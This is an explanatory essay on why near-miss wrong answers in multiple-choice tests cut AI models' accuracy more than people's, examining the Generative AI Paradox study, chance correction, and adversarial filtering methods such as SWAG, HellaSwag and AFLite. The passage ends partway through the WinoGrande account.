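# Why hard wrong answers hurt AI models more than people, and what this shows about understanding

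## The asymmetry and the argument built on it

Researchers often test AI models with multiple-choice questions. Many school examinations use the same format, so models and people can be compared directly. The difficulty of such a test depends heavily on the wrong answers. In some experiments, when testers replaced plainly wrong options with nearly right ones, people scored about the same as before but models did much worse. Peter West and colleagues reported such a gap between people and GPT-4 in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), and wrote that the gap "raises questions about the true extent of these models' understanding".

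The asymmetry is that accuracy falls more for models than for people when hard items replace easy ones. Some researchers take this as a sign that models do not understand the material. Others attribute it to how testers chose the hard items, scored the answers or tested the people.

### An item with an easy and a hard wrong answer

Suppose a test-taker has to pick the correct summary of this invented news passage: "Harwick's town council voted on Tuesday to close the old swimming pool. Maria Dent, who proposed the closure, argued that repairs would cost more than a new building. Paul Reyes voted against it and wanted a second survey." The correct summary is "Harwick will close its pool after Maria Dent argued that repairs would cost more than a new building."

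Choosing a summary, unlike writing one, is a discriminative task, in which the test-taker selects from given options or categories, as when labelling a photograph "cat" or "dog". The wrong options are called negatives, or distractors. "A volcano in Iceland has erupted for the third time this year" would be an easy negative, because anyone who notices that the passage is about a swimming pool can reject it. A hard negative closely resembles the right answer but differs in a detail that matters: "Harwick will close its pool after Paul Reyes argued that repairs would cost more than a new building." Rejecting this option requires a grasp of who argued what.

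Swapping a name for another from the same text is an established way to make hard negatives, and West and colleagues used a version of it. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026), a study of training data for search systems, similarly classes negatives as good if they stay on topic and change one fact, such as the person or the time, and as poor if they drift into vague background.

This definition calls a wrong option hard because of what it resembles, regardless of whether it fools people or models. If testers called an option hard only when models fell for it, the asymmetry would follow almost from the definition, because people and models do not always struggle with the same questions. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, gave 18 language models multiple-choice items from American school tests and Cambridge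 English exams, for which they also had students' answers. The models' confidence in the right option rose only weakly with the share of students who had chosen it, and on some fourth-grade history items it fell as that share rose.

### Chance level and human baseline

The chance level is the score that random answers would get on average, which is 1/*k* when each item has *k* options. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, drew questions about images from ten benchmarks whose items offer between two and five options, so a guesser would score 50% on some and 20% on others. A loss of 20 points therefore means different things on different tests. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, correct for this when they delete words from test sentences, and their formula also suits a change from easy to hard negatives. It gives the share of above-chance accuracy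 that a system keeps:

*R* = 100 × (accuracy on hard items − *c*) / (accuracy on easy items − *c*)

Here *c* is the chance level. If there are two options, a model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 70% keeps half of its above-chance accuracy, since (70 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 1/2. With five options, it keeps about 71%. An *R* of zero means that the model does no better than guessing. A clearly negative *R* means that it does worse than guessing, as happens when it prefers a wrong option to the right one.

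A human baseline is the accuracy people reach on the same items, together with how researchers measured it. The method of measurement is easy to neglect, but Kang and colleagues found that human accuracy on a single benchmark varied by up to 24 percentage points, depending on how long people saw the image and whether they read the question first.

### Three things called "adversarial"

Much of the evidence about the asymmetry comes from research on "adversarial" tests, and writers use the word in several ways. In the broad sense, an adversarial input is one that somebody built or selected because it makes some model fail. In the narrow sense, an adversarial example is an image changed by a small computed amount so that a model misclassifies it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) uses "adversarial example" in roughly the broad sense but notes that much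 of the literature reserves it for a small change to an input that the model had handled correctly. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) objects to the loose usage, arguing that a precise definition exists.

Testers can make the wrong options tempting without changing the passage, the question or the right answer. A tempting wrong option, called a hard negative, is also an adversarial input if the tester kept it because a model had chosen it.

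Testers can also reword or alter the problem itself. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked models to predict the output of short computer programs, both when the programs were rewritten without changing their meaning and when their inputs were changed. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a distracting sentence to the end of a passage. One passage named John Elway as the quarterback who played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The added sentence said that an invented quarterback, Jeff Dean, had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". When asked who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the model answered Elway before the sentence was added and Dean afterward.

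The remaining manipulation is a computed change to an image. In the standard illustration, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda leads a classifier to label it a gibbon, although a person sees no difference. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) describe the usual method in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. Starting from an image *X* and a wrong label *t*, a program searches for a new image *X′* that makes the wrong label as probable as possible. It does this by minimising −log *P*(*t* | *X′*), where *P* is the probability that the model assigns to the label. No pixel value may change by more than a small amount, ε. At each step, the program uses the model's internal parameters to calculate which pixel changes would raise the probability of *t*. Nobody can read the corresponding parameters of a human brain, so the same search cannot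 be run on a person.

A model misled by an altered image makes nearly the opposite mistake from one misled by a swapped name. Jia and Liang describe image classifiers as overly sensitive because they treat two pictures of the same thing as different. They describe reading systems as overly stable because such a system may treat "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as the same. The Reyes option tests for excessive stability, which people can show too. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Moses illusion", in which people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark readily answer "two", although Noah built the Ark. People's resistance to faint patterns in photographs is therefore poor evidence that they notice a changed name.

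### The argument in four premises

Jia and Liang gave an early form of the inference for text. They held that ordinary accuracy scores leave it unclear how far reading systems understand language, and showed that the average score of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36% once distracting sentences were present. Applied to hard negatives and set out in full, the argument runs:

1. People are about as accurate on hard items as on easy ones.
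2. Models lose much accuracy when hard items replace easy ones.
3. The test is fair to both, and its hard items have correct answers.
4. A system that understood the material would not lose accuracy in this way.

Therefore models do not understand the material, or understand it less than people do.

The argument can conclude either that models don't understand or that they understand only to some degree, and the second conclusion fits most results better. A model that keeps half of its above-chance accuracy on hard items can still tell many right answers from near misses, so we would need some other reason to say it doesn't understand at all.

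Grzankowski and colleagues analyse a similar argument under the name "robustness strategy". On this strategy, a model that has some capacity should perform robustly on every task for which that capacity is enough. If the model fails one such task, the capacity no longer best explains its successes elsewhere, so we should be less confident that the model has it. This version does not mention people. In the four-premise version, human scores show that the hard items are solvable. They also support premise 4, because people are the standard example of a system that understands. If people lost as much accuracy as models did, anyone who accepted premise 4 would have to say that people do not understand the material either.

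### Which evidence bears on which premise

Testing Premise 1 requires human scores on easy and hard versions of the same items, under stated conditions, and the premise could turn out false. Elsayed and colleagues point out that an adversarial example only has to cause a mistake. If it also had to cause a difference from human judgement, no image could count as an adversarial example for people, and people would be immune by definition.

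The evidence for premise 2 is model scores, which go out of date quickly. For *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a team at Google wrote elementary questions that at least one model from a small panel had failed at least once, and kept those that at least three of four people solved. The best five of the models tested later answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, while individual people had answered 91% correctly on the questions from which the team derived the rest. Large gaps remain on other tests. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96% on a set of visual puzzles, and the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 11%. Those puzzles required free answers, so they show a gap in vision but don't show that wrong options caused it.

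There is also some reason to expect losses on any given task to shrink as models get better at it. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions from six datasets, worded or formatted in 24 ways that should not affect the answer. Models answered more consistently on datasets where they were more accurate, and accuracy accounted for 92% of the variation in consistency. The paper tested paraphrases, stray characters and similar noise but not deliberate attacks, and a well-made hard negative is closer to an attack than to noise.

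Premise 3 depends on whether the gap is a benchmark artefact, meaning that it comes from how the test was built, scored or administered rather than from the ability the test is meant to measure. One possible source is uneven administration. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that human participants may receive instructions and practice trials while models receive neither. Wrong answer keys are another possible source, and they are not rare. Kelly and colleagues audited 251 groups of related questions whose lead question most human raters had already solved, and discarded 115 for ambiguous wording, faulty variants or inaccurate reference answers.

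Experiments alone cannot settle premise 4, because it links a score to a capacity. The usual objection distinguishes competence, the capacity a system has, from performance, what it shows of that capacity in a particular test. In an example from *Agentic Large Language Models*, a child fails a test of whether she understands that other people can hold false beliefs, only because she does not follow the wording of the question. Experiments can still help by showing why a model failed, for instance whether the format caused the failure.

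They can also show that the reverse of premise 4 is unsafe to assume. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed every noun from pairs of sentences and had models judge whether one sentence followed from the other. On one widely used dataset, the models that answered without first reasoning kept between 36% and 72% of their above-chance accuracy, although human readers in earlier work had found many such items difficult or impossible. Much of the score came from cues left in the wording. A model can keep its accuracy on altered text without understanding what it reads, so a small loss on hard items would not prove understanding.

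### The weaker conclusion

A more modest conclusion, which does not need premise 4, is that models and people rely on different cues. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) draws this conclusion from adversarial examples. If a change that people ignore flips a model's answer, the model is using some feature that people are not. For instance, the texture of knitwear is a good guide to which photographs show sweaters, but people do not use it. West and colleagues also favour a similar conclusion when they write of a different "configuration" of intelligence in models.

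This leads easily to the stronger claim, for which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes a rule of caution. Researchers should not credit a model with a higher ability when a simple cue is enough to explain its success. A model that matched summaries to passages by shared words would do well when the wrong answer was the volcano and badly when it was Paul Reyes. Under this rule, researchers would not credit it with understanding for its success on the easy volcano item. The rule applies only once somebody has shown that the model uses the cue, and a drop in accuracy suggests such a cue without identifying it.

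The weaker conclusion, that people and models work differently, also holds when the asymmetry is reversed. *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, includes questions about which objects are closer or further left, and harder ones that depend on a distance threshold. On its real scenes, people fell from 87% on the relational questions to 71% on the threshold questions, while GPT-6 Astra fell from 94% to 86%. The comparison is only indicative, because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. The added difficulty also came from the type of question rather than the wrong options. The result still supports the weaker conclusion, but taken with premise 4, it would also imply that people understand the scenes less well than GPT-6 Astra does. A more natural explanation is that people understand the scenes but are poor at estimating distances. Anyone who prefers that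 explanation needs a reason to reject a similar one when a model misses a swapped name.

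## The 2023 experiment that compared people and models on easy and hard negatives

*The Generative AI Paradox* reports that in 2023, GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article every time when the wrong summaries were easy negatives, but only 19% of the time when they were hard ones. People kept "a consistently high level of accuracy" on both. The models in that study are several generations old, so their scores don't show what models can do in 2026. The study's design is still worth examining because 19% is lower than guessing would give, which a lack of understanding alone cannot explain.

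### The hypothesis and its two tests

West and colleagues did not set out to study hard negatives. Their subject was the relation between producing something and understanding it. A person who can write an expert summary can nearly always recognise one too. The team suspected that this does not hold for models, whose training rewards them directly for reproducing text and only indirectly for understanding it. They called the idea the Generative AI Paradox and put it as a formula:

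*g*(human, *t*) = *g*(model, *t*) ⟹ *u*(human, *t*) − *u*(model, *t*) > ε

Here *t* is a task, *g* is a score for producing answers, *u* is a score for understanding, and ε is a reasonably large margin. In words, if a person and a model write equally good answers, the person will understand the task better than the model by more than ε. The model's two scores may come from different systems, one that generates answers and one that judges them.

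The formula compares models with people, so it does not imply that models write better than they judge. A model could judge answers more accurately than it writes them and still fit the formula, as long as people judge even more accurately.

The team measured *u* with two tests. In the selective test, a model had to choose the right answer from a set of options. In the interrogative test, a model answered questions about a text or picture that a model had produced.

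The selective test in language used 13 datasets. Five cover common sense (CommonSenseQA, SocialIQA, HellaSwag, PIQA and αNLG/αNLI), three cover dialogue (Mutual+, DREAM and FaithDial), two cover reading comprehension (Topioca and RACE), and two ask whether one statement supports another (WaNLI and δ-NLI). The last, XSUM, asks for one-sentence summaries of news articles. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered 500 items per dataset, once by writing an answer and once by choosing one. Crowd workers judged whether the models' written answers and the datasets' own human-written answers were acceptable, and took the multiple-choice versions themselves. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model wrote better answers than people but was worse at choosing them, and on 7 of those, both models did.

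In the interrogative test, GPT-4 would, for example, write an article to fit an XSUM summary and then have to pick that summary out of several. People answered questions about the model's text more accurately than the model did. The team assumed that people would be nearly perfect on questions about their own writing and did not test this. In the image version, Midjourney generated images from 100 prompts, and other models answered 1,871 questions about them. People were right 96% to 98% of the time, depending on the source of the prompts. The best model from the BLIP family, which answers questions about images, scored between 85% and 92.5%, and Google's chatbot Bard scored between 56% and 74%.

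Some of the paper's example errors are debatable. In one story by GPT-4, three friends decide to build a house "after years of saving money and sketching designs", and one of them, Bob, then sketches a two-storey country house. Asked how many times Bob sketched the house, GPT-4 replied that the story mentions him doing so once. The team counted this as an error, reasoning that Bob had sketched many designs over the years. But the story attributes the earlier sketches to the friends as a group, and a careful reader could well give GPT-4's answer. The example comes from a small set of hand-written questions and did not count toward the scores. It does show how easily a defensible reading can be marked as a failure of understanding when it differs from the answer key, and the same problem comes up with the hard negatives.

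### How the team made the wrong answers

Eleven of the 13 datasets came with their own wrong options. The other two, XSUM and FaithDial, had none because they were designed for writing tasks, so the team had to supply the negatives and could vary how tempting they were. All of the study's evidence about easy and hard negatives in text comes from these two datasets. In FaithDial, the task is to provide the next line of a conversation while staying true to a short passage of background knowledge.

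The preprint of *The Generative AI Paradox* describes three grades of negative:

- An easy negative is the right answer to some other item, picked at random.
- A moderately hard negative is the right answer with up to two entities, such as names, swapped for others drawn at random from the dataset's training data.
- A hard negative is a new answer that GPT-4 wrote from a falsified version of the source.

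The version that the team published at a conference in 2024 keeps only the easy and hard grades. To make a hard negative, the team worked in this order:

1. They took the source, meaning the news article or the background passage.
2. They replaced up to two entities in it with others of the same type from the same document, so that no option would give itself away by a name from an unrelated story.
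3. They gave the falsified source to GPT-4, which wrote a summary or a reply based on it.
4. They offered the result as a wrong option to test-takers who had the original source in front of them.

In the passage about the Harwick swimming pool, step 2 could replace "Maria Dent" with "Paul Reyes" in the sentence about repair costs. Given the altered passage, GPT-4 might write the summary that wrongly credits Reyes with the argument.

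### A score below chance

The published paper specifies three negatives for each task, and a sample FaithDial question in its appendix has four options. The chance level is therefore 25%. GPT-4's 19% would be at or above chance only with six or more options. By the measure of retained above-chance accuracy, with *c* = 25, GPT-4 kept

*R* = 100 × (19 − 25) / (100 − 25) = −8%

A score of 19% on 500 items is 95 right answers. Random guessing would score that low in only about one test in a thousand. The team let GPT-4's answers vary at random between runs, but this would pull a score towards 25%, not below it.

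A model that could not tell the four summaries apart would have scored about 25%. GPT-4 scored 19%, so it evidently could tell them apart to some extent and leaned towards the wrong ones. If it always picked one of the four, it chose each negative 27% of the time on average.

West and colleagues observed that models made the most mistakes when the answers were long and demanding, as in summaries of long documents, and that results differed substantially between XSUM and FaithDial. Length and difficulty could lower a model's accuracy to chance, but they don't explain why it would fall below chance.

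The options alone can push a model's score below chance. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions about law, researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the options without the question, and it chose the right answer 38.6% of the time. When they replaced the wrong options with correct answers to other questions, matched for type and length, that score fell to 16.8%. Accuracy with the question shown fell much less, from 79.2% to 74.6%. Because the model had no question to read when it scored 16.8%, that score reflects only how the options looked beside one another.

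GPT-4 had written all three wrong XSUM options and a person had written the right one, which was an obvious difference between them.

### Whether GPT-4 preferred model-written text

GPT-4's summaries may simply have looked better than the human-written ones. When West and colleagues asked crowd workers to choose between GPT-4's answers and human-written ones across the language tasks, the workers often preferred GPT-4's, which they found longer, more elegant and more informative. A model that ranked summaries by such qualities would tend to put the human-written one lower, regardless of the facts in it.

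Later work supports the idea that wrong answers written by models are unusually likely to mislead models. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, compared the probabilities that a model gave to the true answer and to each wrong one. On 346 questions, wrong answers that a person had marked in advance as the strongest received a higher probability than the true answer about two-thirds of the time. Models had written most of these, and other model-written answers were also among the stronger ones. However, the strongest group had been chosen for its strength, so we cannot tell how much of the effect came from who wrote the answers. Some wrong answers that people had written or taken from real historical sources were also difficult by this measure.

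*Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison, with a set of questions about short videos of young children and the people around them. One type of question is about how somebody responded to an action. Each question of this type has a right answer, one wrong answer written by a trained human annotator and two written by the model Qwen3-VL-32B. Seventeen models gave 15,012 responses to 896 of these questions, and 7,645 were wrong. The models chose the human-written option in 22.1% of these errors and each model-written option in about 39%, compared with 33.3% for each if the errors had been spread evenly.

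A preference of that size would be more than enough to explain GPT-4's score on XSUM. Suppose a model ignored the article and favoured each model-written option over the human-written one by the same ratio, 39 to 22. Given three model-written wrong answers and one human-written right answer, it would choose the right one about 16% of the time.

The calculation is only an illustration, and the video data do not show why the model-written options were more tempting. Qwen3-VL-32B wrote its options from video frames and the right answer, using a procedure meant to produce plausible errors, so they may have been better decoys in substance as well as in style. There is also little sign that models favour wording from their own family. The human-written option drew 21.0% of errors from Qwen models and 22.9% from other models, a smaller gap than a strong preference for Qwen's wording would be expected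 to produce.

Some evidence goes against any simple rule that models choose what they have written. For 113 of the legal questions in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, researchers had Sonnet 4.6 write new wrong options and then tested the same model without showing it the questions. The model seemed to avoid the options it had written, finding the right answer 38.1% of the time among them and 27.4% of the time among the human-written originals. The uncertainty ranges overlap (30% to 47% and 20% to 36%), so the difference may be partly luck.

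Authorship is therefore a plausible reason for the last part of GPT-4's fall, from 25% to 19%, but a less convincing one for the whole fall from 100%. A model that checked each summary against the article would have rejected the swapped names, however elegant the sentence. Style could explain the whole fall only if it had overridden that check on most items.

Either of two changes to the design would have separated the explanations. The team could have had GPT-4 write the right option too, from the unaltered article, so that all four options had the same author. Or they could have swapped names inside the human-written summary, so that all four had human wording. The moderately hard negatives in the preprint come close to the second design, but their replacement names came from the whole dataset, so a model could reject many of these negatives just because the name did not occur in the article.

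### Whether the hard negatives were wrong

The method has a problem because a summary leaves out most of its source. West and colleagues altered the article and assumed that whatever GPT-4 wrote from the altered version would be false. But a changed name has no effect if the summary never mentions it. In the Harwick case, GPT-4 could have read the falsified passage and written "Harwick's council has voted to close the town's old swimming pool." That sentence correctly summarizes the original passage, but the answer key would list it as wrong.

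The paper describes a human check of the image negatives but not of the text negatives, so readers can't tell how many of the hard text options were also correct. Each question had three such options. If each had even a one-in-five chance of being a sound summary, independently of the others, about half of the questions would have had at least one correct answer besides the official one.

Later test makers have guarded against this. For *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a set of questions about Arctic science, one language model proposed four to six wrong answers by changing numbers, categories, directions of change, scope or entities. A separate check then removed any answer that specific evidence in the source didn't contradict, or that a reasonable reading of the source could support. That rule would have excluded the harmless sentence about Harwick's council.

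The right answers may also have had faults. XSUM uses the first sentence of a news report as the reference summary and gives the test-taker the rest as the source. Journalists often put a fact in the first sentence and do not repeat it, so a reference summary may contain an age, a place or a full name that is missing from the source. A reader who rejected every unsupported claim would reject such a summary and could prefer one of GPT-4's. Crowd workers rated the human-written answers as largely correct across the study, but they were judging whether an answer was acceptable, which is a looser standard than whether the source supports every detail.

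People's high scores count against both suspicions, because people should have struggled too if many of the wrong options had been true or many of the right ones unsupported. This evidence is hard to weigh, since the paper shows the human scores on XSUM only in a chart, and each is based on the majority vote of three workers from a group selected for quality. People may also have been able to spot the right answer without relying on the article. GPT-4 wrote the three wrong options from nearly identical texts, so they probably resembled one another, and the human-written summary may have stood out. In the legal study, wrong options chosen to resemble the question also resembled one another, which left the right answer as "the odd one out". It is not known whether anyone in the 2023 experiment used such a clue.

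The text result therefore gives weak support to premise 2, that models lose much accuracy when hard items replace easy ones. GPT-4 did lose accuracy when scored with the official answer key, far more on one dataset than on the other. But premise 3 requires a fair test with correct answers, and the XSUM test may fail that requirement in several ways, all of which would lower GPT-4's score.

### The image results

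In the image version, Midjourney drew both the right and the wrong pictures, which avoids the problem of authorship. The test-taker saw a caption and two pictures and had to choose the one that matched, so guessing would be right half the time. The captions came from four collections: COCO, which has everyday scenes; PaintSkill, which tests objects, counts and positions; T2I-CompBench, which tests combinations of attributes and relations; and DrawBench, which adds rare words and other unusual requests.

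The easy negatives were successful pictures for other captions, and the hard negatives were Midjourney's failed attempts at the same caption. For the caption "a green bus and a yellow tree", a hard negative could show a green bus and a green tree. Crowd workers checked every negative, and the team kept only those on which three workers agreed. This filter favours people in the comparison.

The test-takers on the model side were eight versions of CLIP and OpenCLIP, which score how well a picture fits a caption. On easy items people scored 100% throughout. So did the models, apart from two scores of 98.95% and 99.74% on PaintSkill. The scores on hard items were:

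| Captions | Hard items | People | Largest OpenCLIP model | Best of the eight models | Worst of the eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 52 | 85.71% | 63.46% | 75.00% | 59.62% |
| PaintSkill | 72 | 98.61% | 70.83% | 70.83% | 45.83% |
| T2I-CompBench | 100 | 94.00% | 69.00% | 76.00% | 55.00% |
| DrawBench | 42 | 100% | 69.05% | 69.05% | 52.38% |

The largest OpenCLIP model kept 27% of its above-chance accuracy on COCO and between 38% and 42% on the other three collections. People kept 71% on COCO and between 88% and 100% on the others. Only one model scored below 50% on any collection, and its 45.83% on 72 PaintSkill items could be due to chance. So when the same system made both the right and the wrong options, the models' accuracy fell towards chance but not clearly below it. This fits the suspicion that GPT-4 scored below chance on XSUM because of who wrote the options, but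 the models and tasks differ too much to prove it.

People's accuracy did fall on COCO, by 14 points, while the best CLIP model's fell by 25. That 11-point difference is five or six pictures out of 52, too few to rule out chance. The difference is much clearer on DrawBench, where people made no mistakes on 42 items and the best model made 13.

Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. It reports 345 hard items and 372 easy ones, but the four subsets add up to 266 and 296. Some scores are impossible given the subset sizes. No whole number of right answers out of 52 gives 85.71%, and the highest score below 100% on 72 items is 98.61%, so a model could not have scored 99.74%. These discrepancies are too small to remove the gap on PaintSkill, T2I-CompBench and DrawBench, where it exceeds 15 points even for the best model, but they are a reason not to read much into differences of a few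 points.

The image results are thus better evidence for the asymmetry than the more famous drop on XSUM, but they come from a particular kind of system. A CLIP model gives each picture a single score for how well it fits the caption and picks the picture with the higher score. It cannot go back and count the fire hydrants, so its trouble with near misses shows little about models that can reason through a picture step by step.

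### When checking is easier than writing

West and colleagues report an exception to the general trend of their results. They asked GPT-4 to write under exact constraints, using 13 kinds of task from the COLLIE collection and 50 examples of each. One task asks for a sentence of ten words in which the third is "soft", the seventh "beach" and the tenth "math". GPT-4 did well when it only had to include three given words, and much worse when it had to put words in fixed positions or count exactly. The team then asked it whether its own text met the constraints. On these tasks it was often better at checking than at writing, which the team explains by saying that precise constraints are easy to judge but hard to satisfy.

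Later comparisons have had mixed results. *GUESSBENCH* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used screenshots from a game in which one player builds something out of Minecraft blocks and the others guess what it is. For each of 100 builds, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had to name the build from a picture and a few revealed letters of the answer, and also draw a Minecraft build of the same thing from the word alone. It succeeded at 80% of the drawings and 40% of the guesses.

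Guessing was judged more strictly than drawing. A drawing passed if it contained the right things and looked like something a player could have built in the game, so many different drawings of a caterpillar would pass. A guess had to be the intended word, even though some builds had more than one sensible name. The guesser also had to interpret an amateur's rough construction, while the drawer could choose the clearest design. Open-ended guessing is also not a discriminative task.

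Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found the opposite order, with models learning to verify a fact before they could state it. They invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. At intervals they asked each model to state the fact and, separately, to accept the true version and reject a false one. Verification came first in every model family. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to state the invented facts sooner than the ability to verify them.

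The same order appeared in commercial models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the correct final score 50% of the time. It accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time, an average of 84%. The 50% and 84% are not directly comparable, because a guesser would get half of the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the scores. Corrected for guessing, verification accuracy is 68%, still above 50%.

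The strictness of the scoring explains much of the apparent contradiction between these results. Writing looks easy when many answers count as good, as with a summary, a dialogue reply or a drawing of a caterpillar, and hard when only one answer will do, as with a basketball score or a ten-word sentence with three fixed words. How hard checking looks depends on the wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". The 2023 study combined lenient marking of the writing with very close wrong options on XSUM, which favours writing over choosing regardless of what the model understands.

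Neither of the later studies refutes the paradox as the formula defines it, because neither gave people the same two tasks. Huynh and colleagues did test people on their video questions, but only on choosing answers. Five expert raters got 94% right on the questions about responses, and the 17 models together got 49%. GPT-5 mini, the best of them on the publicly available videos, scored about 60%. The wrong options were close to the right answers, and two out of three came from a model, as in 2023. But most of the models were small or openly available, and the questions had no easy version, so it is unclear how much of the gap the wrong options caused.

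Davidson and colleagues did vary the wrong answers for newer commercial models. They asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a song had held a particular place on the Billboard Hot 100, the American singles chart, in a particular week. The false statements named either a random song from that week's top ten or the song that had held the same place a few weeks before or after. Models rejected the second kind less often, and least often when the song had held the place just one week before or after. Leading models in the spring of 2026 therefore still did worse on hard negatives than on easier ones. Few people could answer such questions from memory, so the chart data support premise 2 but don't show that hard negatives hurt models more than people.

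## How choosing the hard items can create a gap

The makers of many hard tests tried questions on a model and kept those it got wrong. Some also kept only the questions that people got right, much as West and colleagues kept an image negative only if three workers agreed on it. Choosing items this way can create a selection effect, in which the test shows a large gap between people and models that are equally good at the task.

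Suppose a person and a model each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are independent, so the questions the model misses are no harder than the others for the person. The model misses 100 questions, and the person gets about 90 of those right. If the test-maker keeps only these 90, the person scores 100% and the model scores 0%. If the test-maker instead keeps all 100 questions the model missed, the gap is almost as large, with the model still at 0% and the person at about 90%.

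A score of 0% on such a test could still reflect a real weakness. To find out, researchers can give the test again, both to the same model and to test-takers who played no part in choosing the items. The results would depend on why the model missed the questions:

| Why the model missed the questions | Same model, second attempt | Another model, equally able | New people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | 90% | 90% | 90% |
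| Fixed errors peculiar to that model | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| A weakness that models share | Near 0% | Near 0% | 90% |
| A wrong answer key | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% |

New people would score 90% rather than 100% because the first person's perfect score also came from the selection.

Researchers can also select questions that favour the model. In the example, the person missed about 90 questions that the model got right, and on those the model scores 100% and the person 0%. Researchers can tell who is better from the sizes of the two sets, but not from the scores on either. If the model were right on only 70% of the original questions, about 270 questions would favour the person and about 70 would favour the model.

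A weakness found by choosing questions that are hard for some models can disappear when other models are tested. For example, the best models tested later correctly answered nearly all of the elementary questions from Google described earlier. Those models were probably better than the ones used to choose the questions, so selection explains only part of the change.

### Replacing wrong answers that a model rejects

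*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method called adversarial filtering. Each SWAG question gives a video caption and the first words of the next one, with four possible endings to choose from. In one example, a woman on stage takes a seat at the piano, and the right ending is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". In one of the wrong endings, she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

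A language model wrote 1,023 wrong endings for each caption. A program then trained classifiers on 80% of the captions to tell real endings from machine-written ones. For the other 20%, it replaced, two at a time, wrong endings that the classifiers easily identified with ones that they scored as more likely to be real. It repeated this with new random splits until the classifiers' accuracy dropped from about 60% to nearly chance. Crowd workers then removed endings that were gibberish or better than the real one.

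People scored 88% on the finished test, while the models of the time scored below 60%. BERT, a stronger language model, soon closed most of the gap by scoring 86%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *HellaSwag* that BERT scored 74.8% even without the captions, so the endings alone were enough to identify most of the answers. The filter could remove only cues that the original classifiers could use, and those classifiers had relied on simple features of style, such as length and word choice.

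The team tried to fix this with HellaSwag. They used a better model to write the endings, added passages from how-to articles, and used BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, as the filter. People scored 95.6% on HellaSwag and BERT-Large scored 47.3%, while random guessing would score about 25%.

Part of that gap depended on which model was the filter. On the how-to articles, before any human checking, BERT-Large scored about 41% when it was the filter itself and 63% when the smaller BERT-Base was. People scored 93.5% on the version that BERT-Large had filtered, so a gap of around 30 points would probably have remained with BERT-Base as the filter.

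The human score also depended on selection. On the video captions, people at first got only 60% right. The team then had workers judge the endings, replaced the machine-written ones that seemed realistic, and kept the 25,000 captions on which workers agreed most. People's accuracy rose to 94%. Many of the discarded endings were presumably reasonable continuations, which a fair test should not count as wrong. But the same procedure would also discard wrong endings that people found difficult to rule out. The 94% is therefore weak evidence for premise 1, that people are about as accurate on hard items as on easy ones, because the team chose the items partly for being easy for people.

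Human checking also raised BERT-Large's score, from 25.5% on the unchecked captions to 51.7% on the final test. The gap between people and the model grew from about 35 points to 42, so most of it existed before anyone selected items for human agreement.

### Removing whole questions with AFLite

Adversarial filtering replaces wrong answers, while a related algorithm, AFLite, deletes entire questions. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) developed AFLite in *WinoGrande* for a large set of questions modelled on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense. A typical Winograd question says that a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and asks whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. A twin question replaces "large" with "small", which changes the answer.

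Crowd workers wrote 77,000 such questions. The team kept the 53,000 or so for which most of three other workers chose the right answer, found it clearly better than the alternative, and could not get it from the nearby words alone. Then the filtering began:

1. The team used 6,000 questions to train RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, and discarded those questions.
2. RoBERTa turned each of the remaining 47,000 questions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
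3. The program trained a simple linear classifier on the embeddings of 10,000 randomly chosen questions and had it predict the answers to the rest. It did this 64 times, with a new random choice each time.
4. It gave each question *e* a score: score(*e*) = correct predictions for *e* / all predictions for *e*.
5. It removed the 500 questions with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer than 500 had scores of at least 0.75.
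6. It repeated steps 3 to 5 until a round removed fewer than 500 questions or no more than 10,000 were left.

In the first round, each question receives about 50 predictions, because it is randomly chosen for training the other 14 or so times. If 40 of the 50 are correct, the score is 0.8, and the question is a candidate for removal. The process left 12,282 questions.

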